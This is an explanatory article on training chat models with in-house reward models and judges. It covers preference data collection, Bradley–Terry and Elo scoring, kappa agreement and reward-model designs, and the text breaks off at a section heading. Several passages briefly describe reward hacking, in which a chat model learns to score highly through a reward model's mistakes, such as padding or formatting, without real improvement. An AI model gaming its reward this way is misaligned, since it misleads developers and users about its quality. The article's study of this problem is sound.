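# Training chat models with in-house reward models, and how far self-built judges can be trusted

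## What reward models and judges do

Reward models and judges evaluate a chat model's answers in place of human readers. A reward model scores or ranks the answers, and developers use its output to train the chat model. A judge is a language model that compares or grades answers so that developers can measure how good the chat model has become.

Developers need a stand-in because no program can check whether a chat answer is good. When they train a model on arithmetic, they can compare each result with the known answer, and when they train it on programming, they can run the code. Neither check works for advice or fiction. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents over 40,000 human preference judgements from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot matter to the reader but are hard to verify with rules. Readers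 can still usually say which of two stories they like better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to help most where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

People can't rate every answer a chat model produces in training. Human ratings are expensive, slow and inconsistent, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, and training needs an enormous number of answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained a chat model whose parameters anyone can download. Reflection's annotators labelled answers to 200–300 prompts every two weeks, while its reinforcement learning, which included coding and other checkable tasks, ran through more than 100 million attempts in four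 weeks. Developers therefore ask people to rate a small sample of answers and train a model to predict how they would have rated the rest.

### The pipeline in outline

The developer first fine-tunes a chat model on example answers so that it can hold a conversation. Suppose a user asks how to decline a wedding invitation without giving offence. The developer has the model write two replies, and an annotator marks the better one. The prompt, the two replies and the label make a preference pair.

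The developer trains the reward model on thousands of such pairs. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build one, which is to copy a language model and change its final layer so that it returns one number for a prompt and answer instead of predicting the next word. A generative reward model keeps the final layer and writes its verdict as text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning.

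The developer can then train the chat model in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

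The last step is evaluation, in which a judge compares the trained model's answers with a baseline's on held-out prompts. The developer reports the share of comparisons the model won. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are public benchmarks of this kind.

The pipeline took its familiar form in 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues repeated the cycle roughly weekly, giving each new model to crowdworkers to gather the next batch of comparisons.

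Both groups still relied mainly on people to judge which chat model was better. According to RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, language-model judges came into use as test questions became open-ended and evaluation began to imitate the training method.

### Rewarding and judging are different jobs

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between reward models, which stand in for human preference during training, and language-model judges, which do so during evaluation. One model can do both jobs, but the jobs have different requirements.

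During training, a reward model typically has to tell apart several answers that the same chat model wrote to the same prompt, many of them close in quality. If it gives them all the same score, a training method that relies on score differences within the group learns nothing from them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore counts how often a training judge gives two answers in a group the same reward. Training also pushes the chat model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake, a problem called reward hacking.

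A judge used for evaluation compares answers from different models, and its verdicts are added up over several hundred prompts. Random mistakes shrink the measured margin, but the better model still comes out ahead, given enough prompts. For example, if people would prefer a model 60% of the time and the judge gets a random fifth of its verdicts backwards, the measured win rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. A consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, does not average out and can put the wrong model ahead.

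One precaution is to use different models for training and evaluation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* used a small model (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B) to supply the rewards and the larger GPT-OSS-120B only to grade the results. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and used one for training and the other for testing. When the two scores diverged, the chat model had begun to overfit. This method catches quirks peculiar to one reward model, but not mistakes that the annotators made throughout, since both halves contain them.

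In practice, the reward model and the judge often rely on the same preferences. Reflection used its annotators' labels to calibrate both the generative reward model that trained Beam and the judge in its "arena", an automated tournament between chat models. One obvious reason to reuse labels is that careful ones are expensive. A better reason is that a judge built on somebody else's preferences may measure something the developer was not aiming at. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports experiments in which one reward model steered the answers and a second, trained on a different set of human preferences, scored them. The improvement was smaller where the two disagreed more, which the paper attributes to the mismatch in preferences. A low score from an outside judge may therefore reflect different preferences, while a high score from a judge that shares its labels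 with the reward model may reflect errors in those labels. If the annotators overrated confident prose, for example, the reward model will teach the chat model to write confidently and the judge's score will rise as a result.

### Why developers build their own reward models

Many reward models are free to download, and public leaderboards rank them. A developer could use the top-ranked model instead of annotators.

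One reason to train a reward model in-house rather than download one is to control whose preferences it learns. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large. A downloaded reward model reflects the preferences of some other group at the time its makers gathered their data, and these can go out of date. Reflection found that its annotators cared most about how fully an answer covered the request when Beam's early versions were weak, and gave more weight to how focused the answer was as the model improved. A developer that collects its own labels can follow such a shift.

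Control is a weaker reason to build a reward model in-house than it used to be. *RLBFF* (2025) presents open reward models that a developer can redirect without retraining, by stating a principle in words at the time of use. This helps when developers can spell out what they want, but presumably helps less with the preferences Bai and colleagues had in mind, which people recognise on sight but struggle to write down.

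Fit is, on the evidence so far, the better argument. The data behind a reward model come from one collection of answers, and training then moves the chat model towards new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, points out that styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the data may become common, at which point the reward model has to extrapolate. Several experiments suggest that the trouble is real:

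- Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark on which they tested over 100 reward models, found that the chat model can come out markedly worse when the reward model does not descend from the same family of models. They conclude that picking the highest scorer on a leaderboard does not ensure a good chat model.
- *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares ways of predicting which reward model will train best. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much poorer guide than accuracy on the prompts used in training, and its correlation with the outcome was negative.
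- In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), reward models learnt from the answers of three different chat models. Each improved on held-out answers from its own source, but only the one that had learnt from the answers of the model in training led to better results on the task.

The last of these concerns mathematics, where a right answer exists, so it applies to open conversation only by analogy. A developer can also get some of this fit without hiring annotators, by training a reward model from its own base model on public preference data. The reward model and chat model then share a base, but the preference data doesn't include judgements of the chat model's own answers.

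Some well-known preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and Nectar, use labels from OpenAI's GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's terms of use can limit how businesses use these datasets. Their own dataset has human labels and a licence that permits commercial use. If a developer is content with other people's preferences, licensing is now more a reason to choose existing data carefully than to collect new data.

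### Bradley–Terry scores and Elo

A preference label only says which answer won. To get from wins to scores, most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between two responses' scores matters. Adding ten to both scores has no effect, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward. The first score minus the second is the natural logarithm of the odds that the first response is preferred. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to one, or 73%.

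The same formula ranks whole chat models when each model, instead of each answer, gets a score. Its attraction there, as *DSArena* (2026) explains for a leaderboard of data-science assistants, is that it puts results against different opponents on a single scale. Such leaderboards commonly use Elo points, familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

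One unit of Bradley–Terry score equals about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues used this conversion between their reward model's scores and their crowdworkers' ratings of models.

| Elo lead | Bradley–Terry gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 44 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |

Reflection fixed the rival model GLM-5.2 at 1,000 points in its arena, and Beam scored about 1,044. A 44-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−44/400)), or about 56.3%, so Beam still loses around 44 of every 100 comparisons.

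A single scale assumes that preferences rank models in a consistent order, which they may not. If people prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 60 to 40, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pairing instead of 60%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) states explicitly that when preferences don't follow the formula, the fitted scores are only its best approximation for a given mix of prompts and pairings. The single-scale assumption looks reasonable for Beam, because Reflection found one dominant quality factor in its annotators' ratings, and that factor correlated at 0.95 with their overall preferences.

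### Cohen's kappa

Before trusting a judge, a developer will want to know how often it agrees with people. The raw percentage can mislead, because two raters who pick at random also agree part of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Take an invented test in which a person and a judge each choose between answers A and B on 100 prompts:

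| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person picks A** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Person picks B** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The person and the judge agree on 40 + 30 prompts, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.70. By chance, they would both pick A with probability 0.5 × 0.6 and both pick B with probability 0.5 × 0.4, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.50. Kappa is 0.20/0.50, or 0.4. Suppose instead that A comes from a far stronger model, the person picks it 90 times, and a useless judge picks it every time. Raw agreement rises to 90%, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero.

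People also disagree with one another, which matters when interpreting a judge's agreement figure. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which would be a kappa of roughly 0.45 if their choices split evenly. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, but the two figures are hardly comparable because Wang and colleagues used a weighted kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, kept only the three most similar annotations for each item, and discarded items where even those were far apart.

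### When a judge's score is evidence

Reflection did check its arena against human raters at the end. The arena predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, and Beam won 56.3% when human raters judged. This is the right kind of check and the result is encouraging, but the close match is probably partly luck. With one verdict on each of the arena's 455 prompts, chance alone would typically move a win rate by about two points. The check also covered only one pair of models.

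Most scores are not checked this way. The developer has only a record of the judge agreeing with people on earlier answers, and the chat model has changed since then. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that its own reference judge's agreement with a fixed set of labels does not establish that the judge's preferences are reliable on the answers a chat model produces later in training. The annotators may also be a poor guide. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their labellers had not written the prompts and could misread what the users wanted.

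A higher score from a self-built judge could mean that people now prefer the model, or that the model has learnt to score well with a reward model that shares the judge's mistakes. When does a developer have enough other evidence to tell which has happened?

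## Collecting the preference judgements

Reward models and judges can both learn mistakes from their training labels, so how far to trust a self-built judge depends first on how the developer collected those labels. The developer has to choose prompts, collect answers, find annotators, give them a scale and instructions, and decide how to combine labels that disagree.

Few developers describe how they collect preference judgements. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of research on annotator disagreement, major developers virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Two exceptions are NVIDIA, which has published its HelpSteer datasets with the annotators' instructions, and Reflection, which has described how it labelled answers while training Beam.

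### Prompts and answers

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took over 95% of the prompts for *HelpSteer2* from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. They removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because their annotators weren't qualified to judge the answers. They sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them and gave the most complex prompts double weight. The resulting set covers a wider range of topics than a random sample of chats would, but it doesn't reflect how often people ask each kind of question.

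Its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, added code, science and 13 languages besides English, but Wang and colleagues told their annotators to skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice. A reward model trained only on this dataset would have to extrapolate people's preferences on those subjects, where a confident wrong answer can do real harm.

About 86% of the answers in HelpSteer2 came from three generations of NVIDIA's own models, and people wrote 6%. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA used 17 models, nearly all from other companies, and always paired answers from two different models. A wide mix makes a dataset useful to more developers, but a developer training one model mostly needs labels on that model's answers. Reflection therefore labelled answers from the latest versions of Beam alongside answers from comparable outside models.

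If the answers come from a mix of models, and one company's models write the best ones in a recognisable style, the reward model may learn to reward that style. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *UltraFeedback* by including strong and weak models from the same families, so that answers in a similar style varied in quality.

### People, users or models as annotators

Hired annotators are the most expensive option and the easiest to control. NVIDIA used about 1,000 people for HelpSteer2, all in the United States, and over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions for HelpSteer3. The science annotators needed a relevant degree, and the code annotators needed experience as software engineers. NVIDIA let the HelpSteer3 annotators search the web but not consult a chatbot, because they might have passed on a model's opinion instead of their own.

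A developer with a popular product can ask its users instead, showing them two answers side by side and recording which one they pick. Users bring a wider range of prompts, often on subjects they know better than a hired annotator would, but nobody checks that they read both answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing answers from two different models or versions, tracking each user's choices over time, and training only on labels from users who seem to be paying attention.

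The cheapest annotator is another language model. In UltraFeedback, an early large example, Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts, collected four answers to each, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the scores consistent, they gave GPT-4 a written standard for each score, showed it all four answers at once and required a reason for each score. They argued that such labelling costs less, scales more easily and improves as the labelling model does.

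The labels were reasonably good. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback agreed with human preferences 66.8% of the time, averaged over four sets of human labels. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about six points more often, though on different material. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also found high agreement between larger open models and existing human labels on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness.

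Consistency also has a drawback, because a consistent bias does not average out. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested for such a bias using 30 pairs of answers in which only one answer had Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Two people chose the formatted answer in 57% of their verdicts, which is close to an even split for a sample this small. Four of the five model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did.

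*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) found a similar gap outside the laboratory. It compared the qualities that language models associate with engaging answers to what users of online platforms engaged with. The models' preferences were internally consistent but did not necessarily carry over to real answers, and they may have put too much weight on explicit logical presentation. The models may still have judged quality correctly, since engagement is only a rough measure of it, but their consistency is not evidence that they did.

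Model-written labels can also favour answers from models related to the labelling model. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 prefers its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it, which can lead to preference leakage.

Having several models vote catches some errors. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, collected verdicts from three models on each pair and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. Where human annotators reached a consensus, it matched 77.4% of the unanimous labels and 57.9% of the split ones. The test covered only 100 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Voting also doesn't correct a bias that all three models share, such as favouring bullet points.

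Model-written labels are therefore most useful for volume, with people labelling a fresh sample to check for systematic errors.

### Scales and instructions

An annotator can score each answer separately or say which of two is better. For HelpSteer2, annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They also directly compared the two answers to each prompt, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released those comparisons.

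The comparisons picked up differences that the scores missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases. They could rate either answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. The scale had no option for a tie, because the researchers wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. If both answers were hopeless, an annotator could mark neither as valid.

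The instructions also influence which answer wins. For the HelpSteer2 comparisons, annotators had to put instruction-following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. The HelpSteer3 guidelines put overall helpfulness first and use length mainly as a tie-breaker, favouring the shorter answer. In their example, a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that names the right winner but the wrong date and city should beat one that gets only the date and city right. NVIDIA asked annotators for both datasets to favour well-formatted answers, so human labels can contain a formatting preference too.

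Annotators also had to explain their choices in writing, which gives researchers some way to check what drove those choices. In HelpSteer3, 49% of the explanations contained words linked to correctness, rising to 62% for science questions. About 31% contained words linked to length or detail, a large share for something meant only to break ties. This count is crude because it includes words such as "thorough" that may refer to substance.

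| | HelpSteer2 scores | HelpSteer2 comparisons | HelpSteer3 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts | 7,118 pairs, ties removed | 40,476 pairs, ties included |
| **Scale** | 0 to 4 on five attributes | −3 to +3, no zero | −3 to +3, no zero |
| **Annotators per item** | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| **Average written explanation** | – | 483 characters | 215 characters |
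| **Weighted kappa after filtering** | 0.791 (helpfulness) | 0.878 | 0.890 |

The strength of a preference seems to be less dependable than its direction. For HelpSteer3, annotators from the company Scale AI labelled the general, science and code prompts, and most often called one answer "better". Annotators from a second company, Translated, labelled the multilingual prompts, and their overall preferences clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A developer that treats "much better" as three times as strong as "slightly better" may partly be measuring how a company's annotators tend to use the scale.

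### Combining labels that disagree

For all three sets of labels, NVIDIA kept the three annotations that agreed most and dropped the item if those three spanned more than two points. Suppose four annotators give a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. For the comparisons, NVIDIA averaged the three remaining annotations and rounded the result. It excluded pairs that rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, from reward-model training.

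This rule removes careless labels, but it can also remove the judgements of a real minority. If five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2, the rule keeps the first three and records a clear preference for the first answer, although two of the five preferred the second.

The filtering also accounts for much of the high agreement in the table. Before any filtering, the HelpSteer2 comparisons had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the closest three annotations and dropping the widest disagreements raised it to 0.843, and removing the near-ties raised it to 0.878. Filtering removes disagreement, so kappa would rise even if the annotators did not improve. For the HelpSteer2 scores, kappa on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, partly because NVIDIA clarified its instructions, but the researchers and their supplier also discarded about half of all annotations.

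For a developer checking a judge, the unfiltered figure better indicates how often another person would agree with a label. A judge that does well on the filtered pairs, which people found easy, may do worse on the close comparisons needed to tell two good chat models apart.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* raises a related objection to merging labels at all. After merging, training rewards a decisive choice just as much when annotators were almost evenly split as when nearly all of them agreed. Keeping each annotator's label would let a reward model learn how divided people are. Even a developer that wants a single score could keep the individual labels, since they require no extra annotation and show which pairs are fair to test a reward model on.

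### Reflection's labelling protocol

Reflection asked for both scores and comparisons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, annotators scored answers on a five-point scale for each of nine attributes:

| Attribute | What the annotator considers |
|---|---|
| **Safety** | Whether the answer handles sensitive matters responsibly without refusing too readily |
| **Correctness** | Whether it is accurate and suitably confident |
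| **Constraint following** | Whether it keeps to any limits or format the user set |
| **Intent understanding** | Whether it grasps what the user wants, including what they left unsaid |
| **Coverage** | Whether it deals with every relevant part of the request in enough depth |
| **Proactivity** | Whether it anticipates needs without overstepping |
| **Focus** | Whether it avoids tangents, filler and repetition |
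| **Clarity** | Whether it is well organised, easy to follow and not over-formatted |
| **Tone** | Whether it suits the context without being robotic, preachy, flattering or condescending |

Annotators could mark safety, constraint following and proactivity as not applicable. They also said whether they preferred the answer to an anchor response. Five people labelled each pair, and Reflection took the mean of the three labels that agreed most. It repeated this every two weeks on 200–300 prompts, using answers from the newest versions of the model. With one pair per prompt, that comes to 1,000–1,500 preference labels a round. A win rate measured on 250 prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a round can detect only large changes in preferences.

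The 0.95 correlation between overall preference and the single quality factor behind these scores may arise partly because annotators who like an answer score it higher on everything. The nine scores would then partly repeat one overall impression. Averaging the three closest labels probably also strengthens the correlation, since it removes some of the disagreement.

### Why old labels go stale

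As Beam improved, annotators' priorities moved from coverage to focus, but their underlying standards may not have changed. When early versions of a model often miss half the question, annotators usually prefer the more complete answer. Once nearly every answer is complete, they prefer the one with less padding.

HelpSteer2 shows much the same pattern. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in the original HelpSteer dataset, which used weaker models, to 0.50 in HelpSteer2, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Answers in HelpSteer2 averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, which left little room for differences. The two datasets also used different kinds of prompts and labelling procedures, so stronger models may not explain the whole change.

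An old label can therefore be right about its own pair and still mislead. A reward model trained on Beam's early labels would have learnt to prefer answers that cover more. If Reflection had kept using it, training would have pushed Beam to add material to answers that were already complete, and a judge built on the same labels would have scored the padding as an improvement. Reflection says fresh labels on the trained model's own answers are the only reliable way to detect this kind of divergence.

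### Rising standards among voters

People's standards can change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can choose either answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers took 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only pairs of models whose versions had not changed, so that changes in the models could not explain any trend.

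For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. In 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. When the researchers compared returning voters with their own earlier votes, the rise was similar, at 1.90 points a month, so changes in who was voting can't fully explain the trend. New voters were also stricter when they joined. Harder prompts might have had the same effect, but adjusting for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length only reduced the monthly rise to 1.57 points. These adjustments are approximate because the records did not include the prompts themselves.

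Preferences between the two answers were much steadier. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend that year. The share had fallen in the first months of the study, but those months had far fewer votes.

Comparisons are safer than scores when pooling labels from different years. A helpfulness score of 3 from 2023 may reflect a lower standard than a 3 from 2024, but a preference between the same two answers is more likely to hold. Changing standards can still affect comparison data. NVIDIA dropped any HelpSteer3 pair that even one annotator marked as having no valid answer, so stricter annotators would have changed which pairs stayed in the dataset.

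Chen and colleagues also tested a correction. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not involve that model and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could run a similar check by including the same few dozen old pairs in every labelling round. If annotators' verdicts on those pairs change, the annotators or their instructions have changed. If those verdicts hold steady but the weight given to coverage or focus shifts on new answers, the model is the more likely cause.

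## Building the reward model

Once the labelled pairs are ready, the developer has to choose the reward model's inputs and outputs. The usual design, a scalar model, takes one answer and returns a number. Other designs write a comparison or check the answer against a stated principle. Some developers no longer train a separate reward model and instead have the chat model grade its own answers.

### Scalar models

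During training, a scalar reward model scores the chosen and the rejected answer in each preference pair separately. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap into a predicted probability that a person would pick the chosen answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the chosen answer is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.31, and the loss would have been 1.17.

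Training adjusts the model's weights to widen the gap. The size of each adjustment depends on the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, which is 0.31 in the first case, 0.69 in the second, and only 0.02 once the gap reaches 4. Pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly therefore have little effect, while a mislabelled pair keeps pushing the weights in the wrong direction, which is one reason to remove careless labels before training.

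The ordinary loss uses only the direction of a preference. HelpSteer2's annotators also marked its strength, *m*, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". A margin loss subtracts *m* from the gap, so a "much better" answer has to lead by well over 3 points before the loss becomes small. Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which multiplies the ordinary loss by *m*. This amounts to showing the model a "much better" pair three times. For the gap of 0.8 in the example, the losses are:

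| Loss | Formula (Δ is the gap) | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log σ(Δ) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − *m*) | 0.80 | 2.31 |
| Scaled | −*m* log σ(Δ) | 0.37 | 1.11 |

### Regression on ratings

A regression model predicts a rating for one answer instead of a choice between answers. Training reduces the squared difference between the model's rating and the annotators'. If annotators rated an answer's helpfulness 3 out of 4 and the model predicts 2.4, the loss is 0.6², or 0.36.

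These scores are on the same scale the annotators used, so a developer can discard every answer scored below 3. Bradley–Terry scores aren't tied to a rating scale, and those from one NVIDIA model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on a single benchmark.

Developers had little basis for choosing between the two methods, because each public dataset offered either ratings or comparisons. HelpSteer2's annotators gave both for the same answers, so Wang and colleagues could train each kind of model on matched data. They started every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks, each pairing a better answer with a worse one.

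| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1% |
| Written comparison with reasons | 88.1% |
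| Written verdict only | 90.0% |

The helpfulness regression and the scaled Bradley–Terry model are effectively tied, because chance could move a score near 93% by about half a point on a benchmark of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than using all the information in them. The margin loss also used preference strength but brought no improvement, perhaps because it requires a fixed gap in scores for each grade of preference.

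The best model combined the two methods. NVIDIA first trained it to predict helpfulness ratings, then trained it further on the comparisons with the scaled loss, and finally multiplied the change in weights between the two stages by 1.52. The model topped the public leaderboard in October 2024, but Wang and colleagues chose 1.52 after trying nearly 30 factors, so part of the final 0.4-point gain may be luck.

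On the benchmark's hard chat questions, an outside model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, beat NVIDIA's best by 91.4% to 85.7%. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on questions labelled by people, but NVIDIA's trailed by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements, so part of its lead may come from predicting GPT-4's preferences rather than people's.

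NVIDIA then used its reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the model's Arena-Hard score rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Wang and colleagues caution that GPT-4-Turbo, which judged the test, was generally thought weaker than the best models in the comparison and may not have graded their answers well.

### Written comparisons

Generative reward models usually read two answers together and write which is better. Wang and colleagues trained one to imitate the explanations that HelpSteer2's annotators had given for their choices. It did worse than the scalar models, and also worse than a version trained to give only the verdict. They suspect that comparing two answers is harder than scoring one, and that the model learns why an answer is better more effectively from labels alone than from free-form human explanations. They had only about 6,600 training tasks, so a larger or more structured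 set of explanations might change the result.

Newer reward models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model writes its own reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward when the verdict matches the label. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) trained two such models as baselines on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. It used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt received +1 or −1 depending on whether its verdict was correct, and another +1 or −1 depending on whether it followed the required format.

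Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 55.0% when training started from Tulu3-8B-SFT, but fell slightly, from 75.0% to 74.7%, when it started from Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B had already gone through several stages of reasoning training, so it may have had little left to gain. These results don't show whether written reasoning gives a chat model a better training signal than a bare verdict.

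Rewarding only the verdict leaves the reasoning unchecked. With two answers to choose from, a model can reason badly and still pick the right one half the time. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains on people's critiques as well as their choices, also scores the written argument. One model reads the task and both answers and lists one to five points that a sound comparison should address. Another model grades how the reward model's critique deals with each point. The final choice is removed from the critique first, so the grades depend only on the argument.

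Written comparisons also take a lot of computation during training. A scalar model can score eight answers to one prompt with eight short computations. Comparing every pair takes 28 written verdicts, or 56 if the developer runs each pair in both orders to counter position bias, the tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. The bias can be large. *RLBFF* found that one generative reward model, RewardAnything-8B, was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

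### Models that check a stated principle

The main design in *RLBFF* goes back to scoring one answer at a time but specifies what to look for. The model reads a prompt, an answer and a principle such as "clarity", and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. The reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. This is the log-odds that the answer meets the principle, whereas a Bradley–Terry gap is the log-odds that one answer beats another. Position bias cannot arise because the prompt contains only one answer.

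NVIDIA used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to extract the principles from feedback that human annotators had written on the answers to 40,821 prompts. For each principle, DeepSeek-V3 had to quote supporting words from the feedback and record whether the answer met it. NVIDIA dropped principles whose quotations did not match the feedback and principles that the answer only partly met. It then kept a principle only if every annotator had raised something close to it, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. This last step also removed principles based on flaws that only one careful annotator had noticed. In a check of 126 examples, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

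NVIDIA trained this model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models favour substance over style, the new model scored 83.6% and the Bradley–Terry model 78.5%. On JudgeBench, which concerns factual and logical correctness, they scored 76.3% and 68.9%. Most of the RM-Bench gain came from the hard pairs, in which the worse answer is more polished. The new model scored 80.5% on these, against 64.2% for the Bradley–Terry model. On the easy pairs it did slightly worse, at 85.5% against 89.2%.

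The comparison somewhat favours the new design because, for each part of a benchmark, NVIDIA gave it the principle that best described what that part tested. A Bradley–Terry model cannot use such a principle. When the researchers used "accuracy of information" as the principle for every part, the scores fell to 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench. About two thirds of the gain remained on RM-Bench, but only about a quarter on JudgeBench. To get the full benefit, a developer has to know which quality matters for each prompt.

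NVIDIA also trained a version that reasons before answering, starting from Qwen3-32B. This raised the scores to 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, but each task took over 100 times as long. The reasoning version scored 83.8% on PrincipleBench, against 91.6% for the faster version. PrincipleBench consists of 487 pairs of answers in which three annotators agreed that only one answer met a principle such as avoiding repetition. NVIDIA suspects that reasoning models focus on correctness because their earlier training mostly rewarded it.

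### Rubrics that the model writes itself

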